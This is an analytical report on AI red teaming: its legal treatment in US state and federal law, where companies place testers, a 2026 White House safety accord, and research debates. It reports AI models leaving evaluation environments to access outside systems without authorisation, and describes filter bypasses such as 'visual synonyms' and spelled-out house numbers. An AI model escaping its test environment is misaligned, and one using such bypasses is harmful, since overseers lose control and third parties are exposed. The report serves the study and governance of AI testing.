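Suppose the 2024 law is fully in force and Brannock opens a depot in Pueblo, Colorado. Brannock uses a program to decide which applicants for driving jobs get an interview. In October, four of Brannock's staff and two of the supplier's engineers write 400 pairs of invented applications and run them through a copy of the program. The applications in each pair are identical except that one driver left school in 1979 and the other in 2009.

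The program picks 248 of the younger drivers (62%) and 172 of the older ones (43%). Brannock stops using it the same afternoon. The supplier removes the school dates and retrains the program, and in a retest it picks 244 of the younger drivers and 240 of the older ones. Brannock has a person reread every application the old version rejected, and offers 11 more interviews. In December, the attorney general brings a case about the applicants the program rejected that summer.

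This test was not red teaming in the cybersecurity sense. The six testers were organised and had Brannock's authorisation, but they were not emulating an adversary, because a 65-year-old who wants a driving job is not an attacker. They tested one program instead of the company's security posture. There was no blue team, and they ran the test on a copy of the program.

The exercise was plainly red teaming under the AI definition in Biden's order, because the six made a structured effort to find flaws in an AI system, in a controlled environment and with the developer's help. They found discriminatory outputs. Brannock would still have to prove that it followed a suitable risk framework and that rereading the applications cured the violation. The attorney general might reply that some of those drivers had taken other jobs before their applications were reread.

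Brannock's lawyers could avoid the argument about definitions because the test, run by the company's own staff, would probably qualify as an internal review process. This third route makes the confusion over NIST's meanings less serious.

The outcome could depend on the definition in a slightly different case, though. Suppose the supplier runs the 400 pairs in its own laboratory and emails the results to all its customers, and Brannock makes the same repairs. Brannock has not reviewed anything or encouraged anyone to send feedback, so its best hope is the red-teaming clause, which does not specify who has to do the testing. Brannock keeps its defence under the AI meaning but probably loses it under the cyber meaning, although it has done as much for the older drivers as in the original case.

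### Repealed before anyone used it

Colorado legislators first postponed the law's duties from February to 30 June 2026. On 9 April 2026, Elon Musk's xAI sued to block the law on constitutional grounds, and the US Justice Department joined the suit on xAI's side. According to McDermott's *Colorado AI law in flux* (2026), a law firm's summary, the attorney general then agreed not to enforce the law or investigate violations until two weeks after a ruling on xAI's request for an injunction. A federal magistrate judge approved the agreement on 27 April.

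The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which Polis signed on 14 May, repeals the whole 2024 scheme and replaces it with a narrower one, mostly about telling people when an automated system has influenced an important decision. The new law has no defence for red teaming and does not mention NIST.

The repeal takes effect only on 1 January 2027. Read literally, this leaves the red-teaming clause on the statute book in December 2026, and as late as August the Colorado Department of Law (2026) cited a section "as enacted by SB24-205" as part of its authority to make new rules. But the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) told clients that the 2024 law "will not take effect", and in late November Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, called it "never implemented". For a company's practical purposes both are right, because the clause provides a defence, which is of no use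 without a case to defend.

Instead of the old defence, companies get a chance to fix violations after the attorney general finds them. Until 2030, the attorney general must notify a company of any violation that can be cured, and may sue if the company has not cured it within 60 days. A company that broke the law knowingly or repeatedly can lose this grace period.

The new law may even discourage companies from looking for faults. Developers must tell their customers about a system's "known limitations", including known risks. The supplier of Brannock's hiring program would have to disclose a test finding that the program marks down older drivers, but it may have nothing to disclose if it never tests. The reporting duty in Biden's order had the same weakness. A red-team report that a company ignores for six months could also help the attorney general show that a violation was knowing.

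Business groups want to reduce that danger. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked Colorado, on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, to treat violations as "knowing" or "repeated" only when they are systemic or the company has failed to correct them. A company that acted promptly on its red team's findings would then be safer. Crenshaw also objected that the attorney general's promise to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" is not binding. The attorney general must adopt final rules by 1 January 2027, the day the law takes effect.

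### Texas

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since 1 January 2026, has a defence much like Colorado's. A company is not liable if it discovers its violation through "testing, including adversarial testing or red-team testing", through feedback, or by following a state agency's guidelines. The defence also covers violations discovered through an internal review if the company substantially complies with NIST's Generative AI Profile or another recognised framework.

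The Texan wording avoids Colorado's problem because it covers any kind of testing. A court need not decide whether a particular test was red teaming, so NIST's definitions don't matter. All six testers in Pueblo would qualify, and so would a single programmer checking the results. Unlike Colorado's clause, the Texan one doesn't require the company to cure what it finds, although a separate part of the Texan law gives companies 60 days to cure a violation after the attorney general notifies them.

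The defence probably matters less than it appears to, because the main prohibitions in the Texas law depend on intent. A company breaks the rule on discrimination only if it developed or used a system intending to discriminate unlawfully, and a difference in results between groups is not enough to prove that intent. Brannock's program would not have broken the rule, and a company that meant to exclude older drivers would be unlikely to need a red team to discover the violation.

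### California and New York

California's SB 53, also in force since 1 January 2026, refers broadly to assessments of catastrophic risk and never uses the term "red teaming". Such risks include a model helping to kill more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. The law's main duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations.

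Each of these companies must publish a framework describing how it assesses and reduces such risks, including how it uses third parties. When it releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its assessments and their results, and state how far outside evaluators were involved. It also sends the state's emergency services office regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally.

A company could comply by reporting that no outsiders were involved. Customers and journalists would then know this and could ask why. The law has more force when a company has made promises, because the company must follow its own published framework or risk a penalty of up to a million dollars per violation. If the framework promises a month of red teaming by outside virologists before every release, the company can't quietly cut this to a week. But the most careful promises carry the greatest legal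 risk, which may encourage companies to keep their frameworks vague.

New York's RAISE Act also refers to assessments and does not mention red teaming. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would have required developers to keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December on condition that legislators amend it, and the amended law follows California's much more closely. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. The original requirement would have been more useful for judging red-team results, since summaries seldom include how many attempts the testers made or how skilled they were.

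### The bills before Congress

In early December 2026, Congress had three main proposals for regulating the most advanced AI, and none was law. Under all three, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), a new regulator in the Commerce Department would set up a system of evaluations, and the government could block dangerous models.

| Proposal | Who would test or check models | What else it would do |
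|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Trahan) | Independent verification organisations | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | Independent verification organisations | Requires approval before a developer releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy; a discussion draft) | Government evaluators working inside AI companies | Sets safety standards, makes developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, and allows limits on how fast capabilities grow |

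The FRONTIER Act has changed since July, when Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reported on the original version. That version was meant to replace differing state rules with uniform national standards, including independent audits and assessments of catastrophic risk. None of the three current proposals would override stronger state laws, so California's duties would remain in force under any of them.

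Hashim and colleagues discuss evaluations and verification but not red teaming, so their account leaves open whether any of the texts defines it. A definition would matter most in the FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts, under which private organisations would verify a developer's tests. Without one, they could approve anything from a month-long attack to an afternoon of routine questions. Under the SAFE AI Act, the government's own evaluators would choose the methods and could change them as models improved. They would also test models before a company used them internally, which matters because a developer's staff may work with a powerful model for months before the public sees it. But most of that bill's measures would not start until 18 months after it became law.

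## How do companies fit red teams into their governance?

Most of these laws let companies decide where their testers work and whom they report to. A company can put a red team among the developers of an AI system, in a separate risk department or under internal audit, or hire one from outside. Testers close to the developers usually see more of the system and get faults fixed sooner, while testers further away are freer to report unwelcome findings. Wherever they work, testers can delay a release only if someone with authority has agreed to that in advance.

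### Three lines of defence

Banks and auditors often divide responsibility for risk into three lines of defence. In the first line, the people who run a business activity take and manage its risks. In the second, a risk or compliance department sets limits and checks that those people keep to them. In the third, internal auditors review both groups and report to the board, so their findings don't have to pass through the managers they criticise.

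Suppose Brannock Freight is big enough to have all three. The customer service manager wants the parcel chatbot to start tracing missing parcels on a Monday, ahead of the Christmas rush. The Thursday before, a red team finds that the chatbot will tell anyone who claims to be a driver the name and house number of the neighbour who took in a parcel.

If the testers belong to the manager's own project, they sit beside the programmers and can read the chatbot's instructions and logs. They might find the cause of a fault in an hour, and a programmer might fix it by Friday evening. But if the fix will take two weeks, the testers have to tell the manager, who writes their appraisals and has promised the board a launch on Monday.

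If a company's red team works for the head of risk, the manager launching a chatbot can't suppress the team's findings. However, the team may have to wait a week for a copy of the chatbot, and it needs the programmers to explain how the chatbot works. The head of risk can postpone the launch if the board has given her that power. Otherwise, she can only advise the manager and complain to the finance director.

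Internal auditors can request records from anyone and report directly to the board, but they are poorly suited to approving launches because they would later have to audit their own decisions. Their audits also tend to come too late. An audit in February would find the leak after the chatbot had been giving out addresses throughout Christmas.

An outside firm may know more attack techniques than anyone at Brannock, and its testers' careers don't depend on the manager. But Brannock chooses the firm, pays it, decides what it can see and probably makes it sign a confidentiality agreement. If the manager ignores the firm's report, the firm can do little except refuse to work for Brannock again.

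| Position | Access to the system | Independence from the developers | Power to delay a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the developers | Usually the fullest | Weak | Only by persuading the project's manager |
| Risk department | Good, but on request | Moderate | Strong if the board has granted a veto, otherwise advisory |
| Internal audit | Wide access to records, often after launch | Strong for an internal team | Indirect, through the board |
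| Outside | Whatever the contract allows | Strong, except that the company pays | None, unless a contract or a law provides it |

A company can combine several of these positions. Brannock would probably do best with testers inside the project all year, a head of risk who can stop a launch, and an outside firm brought in before any big change.

### Microsoft separates finding from fixing

Microsoft's AI Red Team is internal but separate from the company's product teams. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) counts more than 80 operations covering over 100 products between 2021 and October 2024. The red team only identifies risks, and the product teams have the resources to deal with them. Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI works with the red team to define which kinds of content are harmful under company policy.

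This arrangement suits ordinary security faults, which are easy to recognize as faults. In one operation, the testers found that a service that used AI to process videos relied on an outdated version of FFmpeg, a widely used video program. An attacker could potentially reach internal systems by uploading a specially made file. The people who ran the service updated FFmpeg and isolated it from the network.

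Stereotypes are harder to handle. To test an image generator, the team wrote descriptions, such as a secretary talking to a boss, without mentioning gender. They ran each description 50 times and labelled the people in the pictures by hand. Testers can report those counts, but somebody has to decide what mix of men and women is acceptable. A separate office should be involved in that decision, because testers who set the standard themselves could make almost any product pass or fail.

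Bullwinkel and colleagues do not explain who decides if a product team declines to fix a fault or wants to release the product before fixing it. The Pentagon similarly separated finding faults from fixing them, and some of its weapons programmes left known faults unrepaired. A company that divides the work this way needs someone above both groups to check that faults are fixed.

The number of operations also suggests that many products had only one, although Bullwinkel and colleagues favour repeated rounds of attack and repair, partly because a repair can introduce new risks. Microsoft used this approach on its Phi-3 language models. To test more widely, the team built PyRIT, a free tool that generates attacks and scores the replies. The team still needs specialists to judge answers about medicine or weapons. Its staff also read a great deal of disturbing material and need arrangements that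 let them stop when they have had enough.

### OpenAI chooses its outside testers

OpenAI has recruited outside red teamers since it launched the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022. According to *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024), the company's own staff generally choose which areas to test before they look for suitable people, because they know the model and have seen the early results. They gave priority to the natural sciences, cybersecurity and the model's ability to act on its own for GPT-4, and to misleading images and bias for DALL-E 3. The outside experts can then widen the list or make it more specific.

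OpenAI also decides which version of a model the testers get. Early versions, like those it used for GPT-4, help it learn what a model can do, and later ones let testers try to bypass the refusals. Only the released product has the full set of protections, including enforcement against users who break OpenAI's rules, and by then the public is using it. A red team that can delay a launch therefore has to test something slightly different from what the company will launch.

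Companies have changed products before release because of what outside testers found. Testers of DALL-E got past its defences against sexually explicit pictures by using "visual synonyms", words for harmless things that look like the forbidden ones, and OpenAI strengthened the defences before launch. Outside testers also found that GPT-4o sometimes imitated the user's voice in spoken conversation.

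Ahmad and colleagues treat publication as the developer's choice. A developer might disclose which versions the testers saw and when, the testers' backgrounds, and selected examples that influenced its decisions. OpenAI puts such details in its system cards, but because it chooses what to include, the cards may omit a more serious finding that didn't influence its decisions.

Ahmad and colleagues say that one purpose of outside testing is independent assessment, which reduces "real or perceived conflicts of interest". This is fair for individual judgements, since a virologist with no stake in OpenAI has less reason than an employee to play down a dangerous answer. But the company picks the virologist, the subject and the version of the model, so the scope of the test is much less independent than the virologist's judgement. Ahmad and colleagues also suggest using internal teams where trade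 secrets or legal problems make outside testing impractical, but an outside opinion may be most valuable on those parts of a system.

### Anthropic lets outsiders criticise its reasoning

Anthropic's Frontier Red Team tests whether new models could help with dangerous work such as hacking or making biological weapons. Fortune reported in September 2025 that the team belonged to the company's policy division rather than its technical leadership. In terms of the three lines, that put it closer to a risk department than to the developers. But policy staff also speak for the company in public, which gives them a reason to care how a finding sounds.

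Anthropic handles misalignment, the danger that a model will pursue aims its developers did not intend, partly through written arguments. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that the risk of a deployed model acting on its own in ways that contributed substantially to a catastrophe was "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic published the report with two reviews, one by its employees Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger and one by METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models.

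METR's reviewers judge a company's evidence and reasoning instead of attacking the model, so their work is not red teaming, but it shows what a more independent position looks like. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted text of a later report on Claude Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026). METR reviewed the 11 February version and then the 3 March version, and published both reviews with an account of how they differed. It also promised to publish an updated review if changes in the final public report materially affected its opinions. An expert whose findings appear as one sentence in a system card has no comparable chance to disagree in public.

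METR used that freedom in October 2026, in its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Its best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models low as of July. But METR based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and gave less credit to the company's safeguards and alignment training. It described the report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

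This is only limited comfort, because models keep getting more capable. After seeing examples that the public version left out, METR also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Only someone who had seen the hidden evidence and was free to comment on it could have told the public this. Readers still can't check the examples themselves, and Anthropic still decides what to release.

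### The dismissals at OpenAI

An outside reviewer also depends on what employees feel free to say. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information.

The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests ahead of safety, according to the Associated Press in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared what the company had said about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

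Both accounts could be partly true. An employee can break a confidentiality rule while telling an evaluator something it needs to know, and a company can enforce a genuine rule in a way that frightens other employees. The public evidence doesn't show which account is more accurate.

The dispute followed other complaints about OpenAI's handling of warnings. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) mentions a New York Times report from late September that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. That report concerns earlier events and does not establish why OpenAI dismissed the three researchers.

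A company could prevent some of these disputes with an agreement like a red team's rules of engagement. Before a review starts, the company and the evaluator would list what employees may discuss, which documents they may share, and whom to ask when they are unsure. Employees who kept to the list would have written permission, as Brannock's testers did before they sent any fake emails. The board, or someone else outside the team under review, should settle unclear cases, because otherwise the managers with the most to lose would decide what the evaluator hears.

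### From red teams in 2023 to auditors in 2026

In *Towards Best Practices in AGI Safety and Governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) surveyed experts on good practices for companies trying to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across a wide range of tasks. They invited 92 people from such companies, universities and civil society, and 51 replied. Of these, 98% somewhat or strongly agreed that the companies should commission external red teams before deploying powerful models.

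All but one of the 51 respondents agreed. The researchers chose whom to invite, so the figure reflects opinion among people already prominent in the field. The survey came in the same year that seven companies promised the White House internal and external red-teaming. The statement was also easy to agree with because it was general and didn't specify who picks the red team or whether the team can delay anything.

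On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which contains a different promise from the commitments the White House obtained in 2023. Amazon and Microsoft made the 2023 commitments but did not sign the accord.

Under the accord, each company that trains and deploys frontier models should have four layers of controls and audits. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) gives most of the wording:

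- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they are aligned, during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats;
- an internal team that makes sure the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended and that somebody fixes any problems;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure problems are fixed.

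The accord roughly follows the three lines of defence and adds outsiders and a board committee. The internal team could be a risk department or an internal audit department, because the task described would suit either. Companies can therefore choose the weaker version, in which the team reports to the executive in charge of releases.

None of the accord's four layers, as webindia123 reports them, mentions red teams or adversarial testing. The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes the layers at length, and the term "red team" does not appear there either. A company could use a red team to satisfy the accord, since an "evaluator" might well attack a model, but it could also comply without one.

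The companies agreed to stop their models from hacking into computer systems or entering them in unintended ways, a control that comes directly from failures in testing. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from evaluation environments and accessed other organisations' systems without authorisation. Meta and OpenAI had disclosed similar incidents during tests. The models being tested caused these incidents, whereas CISA's red team once found a back door that earlier testers had left behind. Internal controls therefore have to cover a company's test environments, including any that its red team uses.

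### Why an audit can miss what a red team finds

The accord's auditors must judge whether controls are "operating as intended", which is a narrower question than whether an attacker could get past them.

Suppose Brannock fixes its chatbot by adding a filter that removes addresses from replies, and requires somebody to read the filter's alerts every week. An auditor takes 500 replies from December and finds that the filter checked all of them. The log shows that a named employee read the alerts each Friday. The auditor correctly reports that the control is operating as intended.

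A red team then asks the chatbot to write house numbers as words. The filter looks for digits, so "forty-two" gets through. The filter works as designed, but its designers did not anticipate spelled-out numbers.

A red team can also miss problems that an audit would catch. For example, a team that attacks for a week without success may never discover that nobody has read an alert for months, which an auditor would notice within a morning from the empty log.

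An auditor can get some of the benefits of both by hiring a red team. While the attackers try to extract addresses, the auditor checks whether the alerts reach anyone, how long the employee takes to respond, and whether the company follows its own procedure. This test would be much closer to the Committee's definition of a red team than most AI red-teaming is, because it would show what works for the defenders. The accord permits such a test but does not require it.

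### Deadlines without a finishing date

The September accord set no dates. In early December, the companies met with the administration's AI task force and agreed on some. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists these dates from a White House statement. The list names SpaceX instead of xAI, which SpaceX owns.

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
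|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up a team of its own to watch over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Appoint an auditor from outside the company |
| 31 December 2026 | Make public a plan, with dates, for its technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for these controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene an independent committee of the board to check compliance |

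These dates make a broken promise easier to notice, but the promises remain voluntary. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. Mascellino notes that it creates no new regulatory requirements. The signatories accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told reporters that the accord was only "a start", according to Basu. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reported that, on the day of the signing, Trump said he was considering a 10-person board to police the safety of AI tools but did not name any members.

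Each company has to hire its auditor a month before its minimum standards are due, so the auditor may at first have no standards to check controls against. The auditor might help write them during that month, which would be quick but would mean later judging its own work. It would be safer for the internal team to write the standards and for the auditor to criticise them before the board committee meets.

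Stan also points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could hire a respected firm on 31 December, keep every promise in the table, and release several new models before the firm reports.

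## Does AI red teaming still emulate an adversary?

Some AI red teams still imitate a realistic attacker, but much of the published research describes the attacker only vaguely. Researchers disagree about how much this matters. One group wants AI red teams to return to the methods of cybersecurity, while another thinks cybersecurity had already made the practice too narrow. Others ask who decides what counts as harm and who does the unpleasant work of looking for it. Still others doubt that the term "red teaming" is precise enough to rely on.

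### What researchers attack

*From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) uses an earlier systematic review to compare the stages of an exercise mentioned in 99 papers on AI red teaming with those mentioned in 69 on cyber red teaming. All the AI papers describe attacking an AI component, but none reports planning the exercise with the system's owner, scanning for weaknesses, analysing them or exploiting ordinary software. The cyber papers cover the stages better, though none describes attacking an AI component.

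At Brannock Freight, the first red team chose a gang to imitate and agreed on rules before sending any emails. A typical AI paper would omit both steps and start with the attack.

The difference in targets is unsurprising, since the papers are about attacking AI. The missing preparation is more revealing, although researchers who test a model on their own computers have no client to agree on rules with. Company teams may also be more thorough than the literature suggests. Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft describe the core of AI red teaming as emulating real-world attacks on complete systems, and they use a set of threat models to plan their work.

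Researchers who do describe an attacker often describe very different ones. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, which surveyed 104 papers, found that some assume an attacker who can only send prompts, while others assume one who can tamper with a model's training or use a lot of computing power, so their results are hard to compare. *How to Improve AI Red Teaming*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes red teaming as fairly mature in cybersecurity and its definition as "fuzzier" in AI.

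### What cybersecurity could lend

Sinha and colleagues want AI red teaming to become a branch of cyber red teaming. A thief who wants customers' addresses will take the easiest route, whether that is through a company's chatbot or the database behind it. A team that can test only one of them may miss that route. The researchers suggest adding AI specialists to cyber teams, or security specialists to AI teams.

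Testers emulating an adversary would start with a threat model. Critics have complained that some jailbreak research counts an attack as successful when the model gives out information anyone could find with a web search. A tester with a particular attacker in mind would ask what the model adds to what that person could already do, as OpenAI's weapons experts did when they compared GPT-4 with search engines. Sinha and colleagues also recommend basing descriptions of attackers on evidence about real attackers, and spending the limited time on the most serious risks.

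Sinha and colleagues propose rules of engagement, partly to protect the testers. The usage policies of leading AI companies often don't protect researchers who look for flaws in good faith, so someone who reports a leak may have to admit to breaking the company's terms. Under the proposed rules, the company would set the scope, offer reasonable legal protection and let the testers publish after a grace period. In return, the testers would stay within the agreed limits and report their findings responsibly.

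Cybersecurity also has an established procedure, coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which the person who finds a flaw, the makers of the affected products and sometimes an intermediary agree on when to fix it and when to tell the public. AI developers need something similar because their products often share weaknesses. Researchers once told OpenAI about a way to extract training data from its model. OpenAI fixed the weakness, but Google later released models that had it too. Sinha and colleagues think better coordination might have prevented this. Though only one case, it shows why telling a single company may not be enough.

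Opponents of Sinha and colleagues think AI is fundamentally different from other software. They propose separate centres for reporting AI flaws and separate bug bounties, and fear that cybersecurity would impose the wrong structure on a fast-changing field. Sinha and colleagues reply that attackers ignore the distinction, and that parts which are safe on their own can be dangerous in combination. They add that cyber red teams adapted to the internet, cloud computing and connected household devices.

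This is a good reply where there is an attacker, but it doesn't address failures that nobody provokes. The earlier technologies are also an imperfect precedent, because red teams studied them mainly as things to break into, whereas an AI system can also fail by giving its owner's customers bad advice.

Some practitioners are already using the structure of a cyber exercise. OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0*, which the software security non-profit published on 20 October 2026, has eight phases:

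1. planning
2. reconnaissance
3. mapping the attack surface (the places where an attacker could try to get in)
4. exploitation
5. persistence
6. impact assessment
7. reporting
8. remediation

The first three phases supply much of the preparation that the 99 AI papers left out. OWASP also wants red teaming connected to an organisation's defensive operations, and includes repair in the method. The manual covers safety as well as security, but its phases fit an intruder better than a confused customer. Persistence, for example, usually means keeping access after the first success, which a customer asking about a delivery has no reason to do.

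### Questions to ask before anyone builds

In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) argue that red teaming is an exercise in critical thinking, and that cybersecurity and then AI "coopted" it as a strictly adversarial one. They want red teams to examine seven stages of a system's life: inception, design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement. Their reason is that testing a finished product is too late to question whether it should have been built. They would still test the model itself.

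At inception, a red team at Brannock might ask whether customers need a chatbot at all, when a text message giving the delivery hour would answer most of their questions. At the design stage, it might ask how staff will notice wrong answers. Before Brannock retires the chatbot, the team might ask who will delete two years of conversations containing home addresses. The team can ask these questions without emulating an attacker, and few companies would hire specialists in network intrusion to ask them.

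People have used "red team" to mean both playing an enemy and questioning decisions since the 1960s, so Majumdar and colleagues are only partly right about the history. The term's origins therefore can't determine which meaning AI companies should adopt.

Majumdar and colleagues' version of red teaming is hard to evaluate, as is the US Army's questioning of plans, because nobody sees how an abandoned chatbot would have performed. They ask companies to record the problems a team raises, rank them and check the repairs, and warn that without these steps the exercise is only for show. The steps make it possible to see whether managers responded, but not whether they made a better decision.

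The two proposals are fairly close. Majumdar and colleagues want AI teams to learn from cybersecurity's experience of testing and reporting, and Sinha and colleagues want some security assumptions tested earlier in development. The proposals differ mainly on whether a red team may question the project itself. A company can have both kinds of review, but should probably use different people for each, because skill at breaking into a network doesn't help much in judging whether customers want a chatbot.

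Members of the public rarely get to question a project either. In *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues draw on 26 interviews and observation of three public red-teaming events. They found that these events let people test systems that companies had already built, but not influence systems still in development. This agrees with Majumdar and colleagues but is not fully independent support, because Majumdar and Pendleton belong to the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, which produced Singh and colleagues' report with the research institute Data & Society.

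### Harm without an attacker

In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable for a false statement by its customer service chatbot. The customer had asked a question and believed the chatbot's answer, and had not tried to trick the chatbot.

Testers can look for such failures by pretending to be harmless users. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a person with a history of eating disorders who asks for dieting advice. The tester here imitates the potential victim, which is almost the opposite of emulating an adversary. The test is still worthwhile because a chatbot may have many more users like this than skilled attackers.

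Sinha and colleagues make some allowance for these harms, for instance by telling cyber teams to consult psychologists when an exercise covers users' mental health. But they also tell teams to rank vulnerabilities partly by how likely someone is to exploit them, and the person who asks for dieting advice is not exploiting anything. A team could instead estimate how often ordinary users will encounter the problem. *Reality Check* (2025) suggests combining red teaming with field testing to learn whether flaws that attackers expose also appear in regular use and whether repeated questions from users reveal new flaws.

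An AI system can also harm people who have never used it. Brannock's chatbot once gave someone claiming to be a driver the name and house number of a neighbour who had taken in a parcel. The neighbour was not a customer and had no say in the test. Sinha and colleagues propose a division of duties in which a red team prioritises the goals of the organisation it is testing. If Brannock cares only about false refund claims, the threat model leaves out harm to the neighbour.

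Singh and colleagues ask whose interests a red team protects, and whether it treats the public as people to protect or as a resource. This question is hard to answer with the cybersecurity model, because an ordinary client pays to protect its own business. Companies could let outsiders, such as a regulator or a consumer group, add risks to the threat model. Coordinated disclosure is a modest precedent, since it requires security specialists to consider people other than their client.

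People also disagree about what is harmful. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* sorted the 104 papers it reviewed by whether they studied risks that people define differently, such as hate speech, or risks that nearly everybody would want to prevent, such as leaking private information. It put 69 papers in the first group and 19 in the second, while 14 covered both and two covered neither. Some of this sorting is debatable. For example, the paper put bomb-making instructions in the first group because some people would accept them in some contexts, but many governments would object to them.

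A threat model can describe who wants hateful text and how they might get it, but somebody still has to decide which text is hateful. Gillespie and colleagues compare AI companies with early social media platforms, whose employees wrote the rules and often underestimated harm to women and minorities. They fear that AI developers will repeat the mistake by settling such questions privately. Publishing the criteria before a test would let outsiders see which harms the company had chosen to look for, though people would still disagree about what counts as harmful.

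### The cost to testers

An AI red-teamer may have to think like a racist or a sex trafficker, write requests that such a person would make, and read the answers, whereas a cyber red team may spend a month looking at passwords and server logs. Gillespie and colleagues draw on research into content moderators, some of whom developed post-traumatic stress disorder after repeated exposure to disturbing material. They add that playing an adversary also risks "moral injury", which is distress at having acted against one's own moral code.

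Nobody knows how common this is among AI red-teamers. Gillespie and colleagues, in an essay rather than a new study, say that little research exists on the subject. They also question claims that an event was safe because nobody used the on-call therapists, since people may be too embarrassed to ask for help or may not know it is available.

Employees who red-team AI models usually have secure jobs but may be unable to refuse an assignment or speak publicly about it. Outside experts sometimes receive free use of a model or professional prestige instead of money. Companies can pass the work to contractors, often overseas, who have less protection.

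Working conditions also affect the results. Some of Anthropic's crowdworkers, who were paid by the task, reused templates. A company that reports thousands of attacks should therefore report how long the testers had and how it paid them.

Automation could spare testers some of the worst material. Gillespie and colleagues doubt that it can replace human judgement on contentious subjects, and worry that companies will neglect the testers who remain. Sinha and colleagues want more automated tools but also tell teams to limit testers' exposure and provide recovery services, so cyber teams could learn from AI teams about protecting testers.

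### Flaws that nobody can patch

Many AI flaws have no known fix, unlike most faults in ordinary software. For more than a decade, researchers have studied altered images that fool image-recognition systems, but Sinha and colleagues judge that researchers have made little progress in preventing the errors.

Cybersecurity has a few problems of this sort too. Spectre is a family of weaknesses in modern processors that patches cannot fully remove. The Border Gateway Protocol, which directs traffic between the internet's networks, is insecure by design but too widely used to replace. Engineers block the attacks they know about, make others harder to carry out and add further layers of defence. AI developers can do the same, so the analogy holds better here than its critics suggest, although such problems seem to be normal in AI and are exceptions in cybersecurity. Developers of open-weight models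 have a harder problem, because they cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

Sinha and colleagues propose recording a general weakness separately from each way of exploiting it. If Brannock's supplier blocks one prompt that produces false refunds, the report should list that prompt as blocked and the weakness as open. Otherwise, the finance director may think the supplier has solved the problem.

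If a model will always make some mistakes, the people and controls around it matter more, but AI tests often leave them out. *Adversary simulation*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes the purpose of a red team as testing an organisation's ability to prevent, detect and respond to attacks. Testers who type prompts into a copy of a chatbot mostly learn about prevention. Majumdar and colleagues recommend a dedicated blue team that works with the red team until the system is retired.

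Suppose Brannock's finance director secretly authorises testers to send 40 false refund claims to the live chatbot over a week. The chatbot approves nine. The employee who reviews refunds each evening catches seven of them before they are paid. A test of the chatbot alone would have recorded nine failures, but a real fraudster would have collected only two refunds. If the reviewer had missed all nine, the chatbot's result would have been the same, but the fraudster would have collected nine refunds.

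### The charge of "security theater"

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* also examined six exercises: Microsoft's on Bing, OpenAI's on GPT-4, DeepMind's on Gopher, two by Anthropic on versions of Claude, and the 2023 contest at DEF CON. The exercises had no common scope, method or reporting standard. In the crowdsourced exercises, people spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task, while two of the developers reported six or seven months of red teaming before release. Only half of the exercises led to published examples of harmful behaviour, and no organiser disclosed the full cost of an exercise.

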